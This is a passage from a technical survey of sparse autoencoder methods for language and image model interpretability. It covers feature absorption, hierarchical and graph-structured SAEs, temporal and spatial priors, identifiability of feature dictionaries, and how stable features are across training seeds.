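Every structured design had far less absorption than the flat SAEs, but only the Adaptive Graph SAE had a clearly higher interpretability score. Tree SAE had the least absorption and the lowest interpretability score. Shen and colleagues attribute some of Tree SAE's low absorption to its lower L0, although *A is for Absorption* found that absorption increases as L0 falls.

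The size of the improvement depends on a surprisingly poor baseline. Luo and colleagues also tested flat SAEs of the same sizes on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and found absorption of at most 15.6%. The Adaptive Graph SAE's score of 9.16 would be a much smaller improvement over 15.6 than over the baseline of 51.39. The two groups used different activation functions and data preparation, which may explain part of the gap between their flat SAE results.

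Shen and colleagues then ran three checks on samples of links. The first tested whether the parents predicted the child's contribution on new data better than subsets of those parents and alternative sets of the same size. The second tested whether the child improved the reconstruction beyond what its parents provided. In the third, a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged whether the child's meaning was a more specific version of its parents' meanings. The model was not told which method had produced the link. The samples contained 800 links with one parent and, where the method allowed them, 800 with two or three. The table gives the percentage that passed, first for links with one parent and then for links with several.

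| Method | Prediction | Added content | Meaning | All three, whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAEs, graph added afterwards | 71.50 / 32.63 | 75.50 / 65.75 | 69.13 / 58.25 | 40.63 |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph added afterwards | 60.38 / 35.38 | 66.25 / 57.00 | 30.38 / 35.00 | 25.44 |
| Matryoshka SAE, tree added afterwards | 48.25 / – | 54.50 / – | 24.25 / – | 22.38 |
| Luo and colleagues | 92.88 / – | 92.13 / – | 56.88 / – | 51.13 |
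| Tree SAE | 24.63 / – | 24.13 / – | 23.25 / – | 18.75 |
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 99.75 / 97.00 | 97.00 / 91.88 | 76.88 / 75.00 | 69.56 |

The Adaptive Graph SAE came first on every check. Its overall score is not directly comparable with those of the tree methods, because its sample includes the harder multi-parent links. The separate figures for two and three parents imply that about 74% of its single-parent links passed all three checks, compared with 51% for Luo and colleagues' method.

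The checks on prediction and added content closely resemble the conditions the Adaptive Graph SAE uses to select its links, so it should score well on them. The prediction check may also be unfair to Tree SAE. It requires the parents' directions to account for at least 0.1% of the child's contribution. In a two-layer Tree SAE trained on GPT-2, parents and children that always fired together had an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.044, enough to account for about 0.2% at best. A tree that cleanly separates general from specific content would therefore do badly on this check.

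The check on meaning is more independent, and the lead over the flat SAEs was smaller there, at about 8 percentage points for links with one parent and 17 for links with several. Tree SAE also did poorly on this check, so an unfair prediction check cannot fully explain its low score. The check on meaning relies on a language model's judgement, which is an imperfect substitute for a human reader's, and for links with several parents the model was given only short descriptions of the features.

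Shen and colleagues also tested the choice of links separately from feature training. They kept the dictionary fixed and compared parent sets built from separate pairs with parent sets evaluated as a whole. Evaluating whole sets raised the share of multi-parent links that passed the first two checks from 31.7% to 64.3%. Updating the dictionary using the graph raised it only to 69.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from a better way of finding links among existing features, which does not require a structured prior during training.

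Training with the graph did have other benefits. When Shen and colleagues removed the contribution of the best feature for each letter in the first-letter task, the model's preference for the correct letter fell by 3.91 logits (units of the model's raw output scores), compared with 3.23 for flat SAEs. The improvement held for 21 of the 26 letters. Continuing to train a flat SAE for the same number of steps did not produce this improvement.

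### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Each of these groups used its own definition of a good hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues drew on older research on taxonomies to try to establish a common standard. In their example, the general concept "tennis" is placed above more specific ones such as "tennis racket" and "tennis serve".

| Requirement | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Each feature represents an understandable concept | Similarity of the images that activate it |
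| A parent is more general than its child | Share of links in which the parent's images are less alike than the child's |
| Siblings are related | Similarity between the siblings' images |
| The parent is active whenever the child is | Share of the child's images on which the parent is active |
| The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | Share of their joint images on which this holds |
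| The parent is often accompanied by some child | Share of the parent's images on which at least one child is active |
| The parent is stronger when its children are | Rank correlation with the strongest child |

The last requirement addresses a weaker form of absorption, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Suppose the activation of "tennis" is 1 − 0.3s, where s is the strength of "tennis racket". As s rises from 1 to 3, the activation of "tennis" falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Because "tennis" stays active, a test that checks only whether it is active would not detect this, and Tree SAE's gate would not prevent it.

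They trained six kinds of SAE on embeddings from CLIP, from a second image model, DINOv2, and from the image patches in the language model Gemma 4. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build each graph and another 500,000 to evaluate it. They linked a parent to a child only if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurred while the parent was active. This rule largely ensures that the parent is active when the child is, so the other measurements are more informative. Muchane and colleagues' design already has links, so it did not need this step.

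The measures do not need a known hierarchy, but Grandien and colleagues checked some of them against the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In 94% of parent-child links, the parent's images were less alike than the child's, as expected of a broader class.

On CLIP, each SAE had about 6,140 features. The graphs had the following shapes, averaged over three training runs:

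| SAE | Features in the graph | Links | Features at level three or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Muchane and colleagues | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second Matryoshka SAE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, nests the number of active features instead of the dictionaries. It has to reconstruct the input from its 64 strongest activations, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. The sixth design, which applies different penalties to fixed groups of features, did no better than TopK.

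The ordinary TopK SAE already had features that formed sensible groups. Its parents were mostly more general than their children, and siblings were similar. But when a parent was active, usually none of its children were, and parent and child activation strengths did not match well. Nested dictionaries made the activations more consistent, but their features were mostly broad, with no clear difference in generality between parent and child. In Muchane and colleagues' SAE, parents were nearly always *more* specific than their children, mainly because the children were incoherent.

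Nested sparsity produced the deepest hierarchy and the most consistent activity. One feature for birds had a child for chickens, which had children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird feature also had angels beneath it, probably because of their wings. Another parent grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which look different but share the word "pool" in captions. Some of the depth may come from near-duplicates. About 1,700 features had a sibling with which they shared more than half of the images that activated either one.

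Soft absorption remained in every SAE that produced a usable graph. The correlation between a parent's strength and its children's was positive on average but negative in many groups. The broad pattern was similar across the three image models, which suggests that it comes from how SAEs are trained and not from one particular set of embeddings. Grandien and colleagues used no text data and did not test the designs from *Tree SAE*, Luo and colleagues, or Shen and colleagues, so their results cannot rank those methods.

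They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure. The success of nested sparsity is consistent with this, because that SAE also trains on codes with many active features, which weakens the incentive to leave out a parent. They also propose fixing the upper levels of a hierarchy in advance and letting the SAE learn the lower ones.

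## Dependence between neighbouring tokens and image patches

Trees, graphs and coupling matrices relate different features at the same position. An SAE's loss is also a sum over positions, so its implied prior treats the codes of neighbouring tokens or image patches as independent, even for a single feature. If a disease feature is active on one token, that doesn't change its chance of being active on the next token under this prior.

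Suppose four patches in a row show the same grass. One grass feature could be active on all four, or one feature could cover the first and third patches and another the second and fourth. If every activation is 1, both codes have the same L0 and L1 penalty. Mencattini and colleagues prove that reordering an image's patches together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. They call splitting the grass between two features fragmentation, where several features share one concept and each leaves holes in the region it should cover.

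Neighbouring tokens or patches can get coherent codes because their activations already carry information from their surroundings, and an encoder gives similar codes to similar vectors. But when a coherent code and a fragmented one fit equally well, the loss has no term that favours the coherent one.

### How much the context predicts

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues measured how far a token's activation vector depends on earlier ones in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A weighted sum of the previous 500 vectors accounted for up to 80% of its variance. By chance, 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22%. Activations also varied along more dimensions as the text went on, whereas an SAE's prior on the number of active features is the same at every position.

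These are correlations between whole vectors. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) examines single features of ordinary SAEs. After a feature fired, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for longer in natural documents than in a control text assembled from sentences of different documents. Past feature activations also helped to reconstruct later tokens, but only in natural documents. How long the effect lasted varied widely between features.

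### A predictable part and a new part

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method proposed in *Priors in Time*, splits each activation vector into two parts:

x ≈ Dp + Dn

The predictable code p is a weighted average of codes computed from earlier tokens, with weights set by an attention layer. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the new code n from the remainder, x − Dp. Only n has to be sparse, so the independence assumption applies only to the part of x that the context does not predict.

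On web text, the method had the same normalised squared error as a BatchTopK SAE, 0.139. Its error was slightly lower on stories (0.139 against 0.152) and slightly higher on code (0.152 against 0.149). The comparison favours the method, because p can have any number of active features. According to Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, the attention layer also adds about a billion parameters.

To find out what each code captures, Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part of equal energy. They then compared which tokens looked alike in each code and in each part, on a scale from 0 to 1:

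| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In 50 synthetic stories, predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word. In the sentence "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable codes grouped the words by the correct reading and the SAE codes grouped them by the misleading one.

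An average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever it averages, so the method's design explains part of these results. An intervention provides stronger evidence. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a long random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words. After enough steps, the model's predictions followed the graph. They then edited the last token's representation to match that of another node. With the predictable code, the model's predictions changed as the graph required for four of the nine nodes, while no other code allowed such edits.

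None of this makes individual features easier to interpret. The predictable code is dense, so there is no short list of features to inspect, and the examples from the new code resemble ordinary SAE features. Training on Llama also often failed, with the new code taking over the reconstruction, until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a deeper layer, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable code never became dominant, and the researchers suggest that ordinary SAEs may have the right prior there.

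### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the sparse code and the token-by-token encoder and changed only the loss. They designate 20% of the features as high-level and require them to reconstruct the input by themselves, as in a Matryoshka SAE. A contrastive loss then makes a token's high-level code resemble the preceding token's code more than codes from other texts in the batch. For one token, it is

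−log [exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + …)]

where s₁ is the cosine similarity to the preceding token's code and the other terms are similarities to codes from other texts.

In a batch of two texts, one about genetics and one about astronomy, the loss is about 0.37 if the similarity is 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts. If the same high-level features fire on both texts, so that every similarity is 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69. The loss therefore discourages features that stay constant by being active everywhere. It links neighbouring positions, but it is not literally the negative logarithm of a prior on codes, because it depends on the other texts in the batch.

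For Gemma-2-2B, the table below includes a measure of roughness, based on each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens. Lower values mean smoother activations.

| SAE | Variance explained | Roughness: all / high-level / other features | Automated interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 75% | 0.13 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka | 75% | 0.14 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 76% | 0.13 / – / – | 0.83 |

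The loss concentrated the slowly changing content in the high-level group, but the dictionary as a whole was no smoother than BatchTopK's. Adding the loss barely worsened reconstruction, and it did not improve the interpretability score.

Classifiers that used a few Temporal SAE features were also better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, with little loss in identifying parts of speech. Identifying the question is the less convincing test, because the contrastive loss directly trains features to distinguish one text from another. Steering with high-level features gave a better balance between producing the intended content and keeping the text coherent, on average over 30 features.

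On the smaller model Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of the preceding one raised accuracy by 11 points for the question but lowered it by 10 points for parts of speech. Replacing the contrastive loss with the squared difference between adjacent codes lowered accuracy by 7 points for the subject and 10 points for the question.

Some concepts may not fit the smoothness assumption. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) argues that conceptual features commonly fire at scattered positions rather than on adjacent tokens. It proposes training on activations averaged over a whole span instead.

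Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3.5-9B. One task was to find another passage from the same document when the two shared few words. The Temporal SAE ranked the right passage in its top five 64.1% of the time, the best result for any token-level SAE, but an SAE trained to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage reached 77.0%. The other task was to detect text in which a model switches from one line of reasoning to another, after the researchers had removed cue words such as "wait". The Temporal SAE detected under 5% of cases, while an SAE trained on passage averages detected 66%. Features trained to agree between adjacent tokens evidently can still depend on particular words.

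Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik make a different criticism, that both earlier methods decide in advance which part of the code should carry context. Their Persistent SAE learns a number λ between 0 and 1 for each feature and reconstructs the input from a running state:

state now = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × current activation

With λ = 0.9, a single activation of 10 gives a state of 1, which decays to 0.9 and then 0.81 over the next two tokens. Most features ended up with a small λ, so their state depended mostly on the current token, while a few persisted for much longer. Learning λ and the features together worked better than adding a running average to an already trained SAE.

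### The Spatial SAE

In images, a patch has neighbours on all sides. Mencattini and colleagues studied the image model DINOv2, which divides each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image, so position provides information beyond the image's general content.

Their Spatial SAE gives each patch a smooth code s, for content shared with its neighbours, and a local code r, for details such as edges and small objects. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to

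Σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)² + [κ Σ rᵢ² − Σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)²]

where the sums of differences run over pairs of neighbouring patches. The first term favours agreement between neighbours, and the last favours contrast. The constant κ comes from the graph of neighbours and is just large enough to keep the bracket from becoming negative. For a row of four patches, κ is about 3.41:

| Feature's activation on the four patches | Penalty in smooth code | Penalty in local code |
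|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.4 |

A feature that covers the whole row has the lowest penalty in the smooth code, and one that appears on a single patch has the lowest penalty in the local code. In the grass example, a single smooth feature has a penalty of 0, while two alternating features have a penalty of 3 each.

The encoder estimates a patch's smooth code from its neighbours alone, then computes the local code from what remains. This is similar to Temporal Feature Analysis, except that it uses surrounding patches instead of earlier tokens, both codes are sparse, and each has its own part of the dictionary.

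### What the 288 wins measure

Mencattini and colleagues compared the Spatial SAE with four kinds of SAE on 300 synthetic runs (60 settings with five random seeds each). They report that it recovered concepts better in an average of 288 runs: all 300 against TopK and BatchTopK, about 296 against JumpReLU and about 257 against ReLU. Its reconstruction was always better than JumpReLU's and always worse than that of the other three.

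The comparison was uneven, though, because the Spatial SAE received the smooth and local parts of the synthetic data separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a related test with 159 configurations, a two-part model that also received the parts separately but had no spatial penalty beat the ordinary SAE 99% of the time. The fair test of the prior is whether adding the penalty improves this two-part model. It did in 96% of configurations at the weakest setting, 83% at the middle one (used for the 300 comparisons) and 64% at the strongest. The penalty therefore seems to help when well tuned, but the 288 wins give little indication of how much.

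### Real images and the cost in reconstruction

On DINOv2 activations, the Spatial SAE had to infer the two parts itself. The researchers used photographs in which people had outlined and labelled objects and regions. For each label, they found the feature that matched it best and divided its F1 score by that of a linear probe. With 16 active features per patch, the results were:

| SAE type | Variance explained: ordinary / spatial | Concept match: ordinary / spatial |
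|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.4% / 52.4% | 57.5% / 65.4% |
| BatchTopK | 69.2% / 52.4% | 55.9% / 60.3% |
| ReLU | 53.7% / 39.1% | 50.5% / 55.5% |
| JumpReLU | 52.2% / 41.4% | 52.1% / 56.7% |

The features matched the labels better in every case, but variance explained fell by 11 to 18 points. The gain is smaller at equal reconstruction. An ordinary TopK SAE with 8 active features explained 61.1% of the variance and had a concept match of 58.0%. The Spatial SAE needed 64 active features to explain as much, and its match was 61.0%.

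Mencattini and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because it falls mostly on fine spatial detail, where they expect few concepts. Their labels cover objects and regions, which favours features with large, connected areas, so this test could easily miss useful features for edges or textures. A language model that was not told the source of the features also rated the spatial ones higher, both for consistency of meaning and for how well they covered an object. It rated only the best feature for each label, from one training run per model.

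Smoothing accounted for only part of the gain. At the chosen penalty strength, using separate smooth and local codes improved the concept match by about 6 points over smoothing a single code, and scored higher in all 14 comparisons. In a simpler version of the model, adding the penalty raised the match by 6.5 points and lowered variance explained by 5.5 points. Making the penalty ten times stronger raised the match by another 6.8 points but lowered variance explained by 26 points, and a further tenfold increase ruined the features.

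### A graph known in advance

The Spatial SAE links patches that are at most two steps apart on the grid. This gives 1,378 links, which are the same for every image. A coupling matrix for its 3,072 features would have about 4.7 million entries to learn.

A fixed graph also can't adapt to a learner's mistakes, because adjacent patches stay adjacent whatever features it learns. A learned coupling matrix can adapt to them, and so can reinforce absorption. Before training anything, researchers can also check whether position matters by shuffling the patches or sentences, as in the controls above.

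These are reasons to expect a prior over positions to be safer, but none of the papers proves that it is. The main theorem of Mencattini and colleagues assumes a fixed dictionary and an "externally specified" graph, and shows that minimising their loss then gives the most probable codes. It does not show that training finds the true dictionary. They also prove that adding the penalty makes the loss depend on the order of the patches, but this does not rule out different dictionaries that fit equally well.

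Knowing which positions are neighbours also does not determine how strongly they should agree, or on which features. Adjacent patches can lie on opposite sides of an object's edge, and a new paragraph can change the subject. Temporal Feature Analysis gives up part of the advantage of knowing the neighbours in advance, because its attention layer has to learn which earlier tokens matter.

A prior over positions would remove only some absorption. Suppose a text alternates between cats and dogs over four positions, and the loss includes a smoothness penalty on squared differences between neighbouring activations. With separate animal and dog features, only the dog feature switches on and off, so the penalty is 3. With the composite dog feature from the earlier example, both features switch, and the penalty rises to 9. In a text about dogs alone, no feature switches, so the smoothness penalty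 is zero for both dictionaries, and the sparsity penalty is still lower with the composite.

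## Why modelling dependence makes features harder to pin down

When several dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, the prior determines which one the learner selects. If one concept implies another, a factorial prior leads to the wrong dictionary because it favours absorption. A prior that allows dependence may not distinguish between the dictionaries, because it can fit the co-occurrences of many different sets of features.

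### Different directions, identical data

The ambiguity is easiest to calculate for Gaussian codes. Suppose that

x = Dz + noise

where the columns of D are the feature directions and z is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. The covariance of Dz is DΣDᵀ, and this determines its whole distribution. Now choose any invertible matrix A, and replace z with Az and D with DA⁻¹. The new code has covariance AΣAᵀ, and

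(DA⁻¹)(AΣAᵀ)(DA⁻¹)ᵀ = DΣDᵀ

The data therefore have exactly the same distribution under both dictionaries, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

For example, let genetics have direction (1, 0) and disease (0, 1), with strengths that have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. All of the following dictionaries fit the resulting data perfectly:

| Feature directions | Correlation between strengths |
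|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8) | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95) | 0 |
| (1, 0.8) and (0, 1) | −0.24 |

Even the sign of the correlation depends on the choice of directions. If the prior fixes Σ to the identity matrix, only the two dictionaries with uncorrelated strengths and their rotations remain. This narrows the choice but excludes the true directions, whose strengths are correlated. With 100 features, A has 10,000 free entries, 100 of which only rescale features. Fixing Σ to the identity leaves 4,950 degrees of freedom, all rotations.

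The Gaussian toy data that Li, Panteleev and colleagues used for variational SAEs have this ambiguity.

### How independence narrows the choice

If the strengths are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the rotations are ruled out too. When D is invertible, only the order and scale of the features remain undetermined. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals, relies on this result.

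To see why, take two independent exponential strengths z₁ and z₂ and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These new strengths are uncorrelated but not independent, because v can never be larger in magnitude than u. A learner that selects for independent strengths will therefore keep the original pair. Two independent Gaussian strengths with equal variance would still be independent after the rotation, so independence would not distinguish the two pairs.

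A prior that allows any joint distribution of strengths would also allow u and v, along with every other invertible mixture. The independence assumption can therefore help identify features, but only if the true strengths are independent.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that a network trained for classification represents the underlying variables of its data up to a linear map, which leaves a matrix like A to be determined. As evidence of linearity, they show that an image model's representation of a dog and a cat together is close to the sum of its representations of each animal alone. But if representations of concepts add up, linear mixtures of them do too. This evidence therefore cannot help choose A, and they rely on sparsity to do that.

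They also describe a comparison by Murphy and colleagues, in which dense and sparse word vectors predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well. But the sparse vectors were easier for people to interpret, with 92% precision on a word-intrusion test compared with 46% for the dense ones.

### What sparsity still rules out

Sparsity restricts A even without independence, because most mixtures would turn a code with two active features into one with many. Suppose each text contains two of the concepts genetics, disease and astronomy, and every pair occurs with varying strengths. Texts about genetics and disease fill one plane, and texts about genetics and astronomy fill another. Any other dictionary of three features that uses two per text must span each plane with two of its directions. Two different pairs chosen from three directions have one direction in common, so that direction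 must lie where the planes meet, which is the genetics direction. The same argument recovers disease and astronomy.

This argument fails when some combinations never occur. If dog never occurs without animal, the dog feature can take over any share δ of the animal content, as in absorption, without changing the reconstruction or activating more features. Sparsity rules out adding some of the dog direction to the animal feature, because every text about a cat would then need a correction.

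The data therefore do not determine where this shared content belongs. A flat SAE's penalty favours full absorption, whereas a prior that does not penalise "animal" when "dog" is active does not distinguish between values of δ. The near-identifiability theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* does not cover this case. It assumes that, for any feature, two codes can share that feature and no others, but two texts about dogs always share "animal" as well.

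Correlated concepts that also occur separately cause less ambiguity, because mixing their directions would require extra active features. A structured prior that still limits the number of active features therefore brings back much less ambiguity than a free Gaussian covariance does. The ambiguity is greatest where one concept implies, or nearly implies, another.

### The animal and dog example in bits

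A calculation based only on which features are active shows which dictionary each prior favours. Suppose 80% of texts mention no animal, 15% mention an animal other than a dog, and 5% mention a dog. A dog text activates both "animal" and "dog" in the true dictionary, but only a composite dog feature in the absorbed dictionary.

The code length of a text's support, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the support's probability under the prior. The table gives these probabilities for each prior at its best fit to the data.

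| Text | Share of texts | Factorial prior, true dictionary | Factorial prior, absorbed dictionary | Free pairwise prior, either dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Another animal | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Average cost in bits | – | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The factorial prior favours the absorbed dictionary because that dictionary's features are closer to independent. The correlation between the two features is −0.10 in the absorbed dictionary and 0.46 in the true one. Under this prior, the absorbed dictionary's features take about 0.11 fewer bits per text to encode, so the factor favouring the absorbed dictionary grows with the number of texts and reaches about 2¹¹² after 1,000.

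The free pairwise prior can match the frequencies of all three kinds of text with either dictionary, so both dictionaries require 0.88 bits. The prior removes the bias towards absorption but gives no reason to prefer the true dictionary, however many texts there are.

The free pairwise prior also accepts dictionaries that a flat SAE would reject. Suppose one feature, with direction (1, 1), fires on every animal text, and a second, "not a dog", with direction (0, −1), fires on texts about any other animal. A dog text is then (1, 1), and a cat text is (1, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, 0), as required. This dictionary takes 1.33 bits under the factorial prior but again only 0.88 under the free pairwise prior. An ordinary sparsity penalty would also penalise it more than the true dictionary, because it averages 0.35 active features per text instead of 0.25.

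Requiring a parent feature to fire whenever its child does, as in Tree SAE, favors the true dictionary over the absorbed one. With "dog" as the child of "animal", the absorbed dictionary breaks this rule on every dog text, while the true dictionary takes 0.88 bits. The data fit both dictionaries equally well, so this preference comes from an assumption about how features should relate.

The rule also allows "not a dog" as a child of the feature that fires on every animal, so the learner still needs a sparsity penalty to exclude that dictionary. But if most of the animals in the data were dogs, the penalty would be lower for that dictionary than for the true one. If dogs appeared in 15% of texts and other animals in another 5%, the dictionary with "not a dog" would average 0.25 active features per text, compared with 0.35 for the true dictionary.

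### How much flat SAEs vary between seeds

Researchers can look for such ambiguity by training an SAE several times with different random seeds, which change only its starting weights. The runs can disagree even if one dictionary is better than the others, because training can get stuck in different local optima. They can also agree on incorrect features. In the example above, every run with a factorial prior could settle on the same absorbed dictionary.

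Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two runs one to one to maximise their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. TopK SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight runs.

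Many of the features that the two runs did not share were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because it tends to fall as more features are active per token (a higher L0), yet raising L0 reduced the overlap between runs.

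Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. The average absolute cosine similarity of paired features was 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because Song, Muhamed and colleagues used a smaller dictionary on Pythia, compared only decoder directions, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Frequent features were also much more consistent than rare ones, with average similarities ranging from 0.96 down to 0.51.

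Very small dictionaries can be even more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an SAE with only 15 features shared 93% of its features between runs.

Learned features can also differ between runs without being wrong. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, an SAE with twice as many features as concepts learned features with a similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Several learned features matched the same concept well, so the pairing of features between runs was partly arbitrary.

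The largest of these experiments is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They looked for each feature's closest match in every other run. They called a feature stable if it had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in 95% or more of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in 5% or fewer. Average results for several designs, at roughly similar sparsity, were:

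| SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK with nested sparsity | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. Many of the L1 features in Song and colleagues' experiments rarely fired, which lowered L1's average stability and may explain the difference.

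The unstable features pointed in different directions from run to run but spanned much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 80 concepts in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Features for the 80 recurred in nearly every run, while features for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. This ambiguity resembles the rotations in the Gaussian example but is confined to a small part of the activation space. The experiment shows that such an ambiguity is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in language models. The practical harm may be limited, because removing unstable features affected reconstruction and the language model's predictions far less than removing stable ones.

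A prior on co-occurrence depends on the codes, which can differ between runs even when the dictionary directions are similar. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. In its experiments on Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.81. After the features were paired, however, the sets active on the same token had an overlap of only 0.40, measured as shared features divided by all features active in either run. With 40 active features per token, about 23 were the same in both runs. A coupling matrix fitted to one run could therefore differ considerably from one fitted to another.

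### Structured SAEs across seeds

Song and colleagues' comparison included one structured design, the Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries. Both versions in the table use BatchTopK with the same number of active features.

| Language model | Runs | Flat SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Nesting made the features less consistent on both models, but it isn't clear that weaker identifiability is the reason. The inner dictionaries have too few features, so they may mix concepts differently across runs. The Matryoshka SAE also has no explicit term for which features occur together, so the result is only indirect evidence about structured priors.

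Other kinds of structure seem to make features more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, nested sparsity made TopK much more stable but reduced the variance explained by 1.6 percentage points. They also cite *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* as evidence that imposing an order on all the features makes them more consistent. These constraints remove some of the learner's freedom, whereas a free coupling matrix adds to it.

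Signed features, which can represent one concept with positive values and a mutually exclusive one with negative values, are another restriction of this kind. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allowing negative activations raised the overlap of active sets on Pythia-160M from 0.40 to 0.63 and the similarity of directions from 0.81 to 0.87. On the image model DINOv2, the overlap stayed at about 0.52, while the similarity of directions rose from 0.84 to 0.86. Reconstruction was slightly worse on both models.

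Correlation in the data may affect stability differently than a structured prior does. Song and colleagues divided 800 synthetic concepts into clusters and drew each input's concepts from a single cluster. As the number of clusters increased from 1 to 100, the similarity between runs of a flat SAE rose from 0.62 to 0.67. This is weak evidence, because the data had only 20 dimensions and random dictionaries of the same size would score roughly 0.5.

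None of these tests covers an SAE with learned parent-child links. Shen and colleagues report "joint stability" for the Adaptive Graph SAE, with a 3.06% change in the graph and a 9.25% change in the features' contributions between successive rounds of one training run. These figures show that the run was settling down, not that another seed would reach the same graph. Their stability theorem shows that the graph stops changing if the dictionary converges and no decision about a link is borderline, but a different seed could converge to a different dictionary.

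Links are also harder to reproduce than features, because a link can recur only if all the features it joins do. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the average feature recurred in about 75% of other runs. If features recurred independently, both ends of a single-parent link would recur 56% of the time, and a child with all three of its parents only 32% of the time. At the 42% rate Paulo and Belrose measured, these figures would be 18% and 3%. The true figures may be higher, because general features tend to fire often and so are probably more stable than average. Even when all the features recur, the method still has to find the same links between them.

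## Conditions under which correlated topics and features can still be recovered

Assumptions other than independence can also identify a unique set of features. Some restrict the topics or feature directions without restricting the correlations. Others require the data to contain enough different combinations of concepts. The easiest to understand comes from topic modelling.

### Anchor words

*Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) assumes that every topic has an anchor word, which has a reasonable probability in that topic and almost none in any other. "Soccer" could be an anchor word for sports. Many sports articles never use it, but an article that does is almost certainly at least partly about sports. A model typically has 50 to 100 topics and a vocabulary of thousands of words, so only a small fraction of the words need to be anchors.

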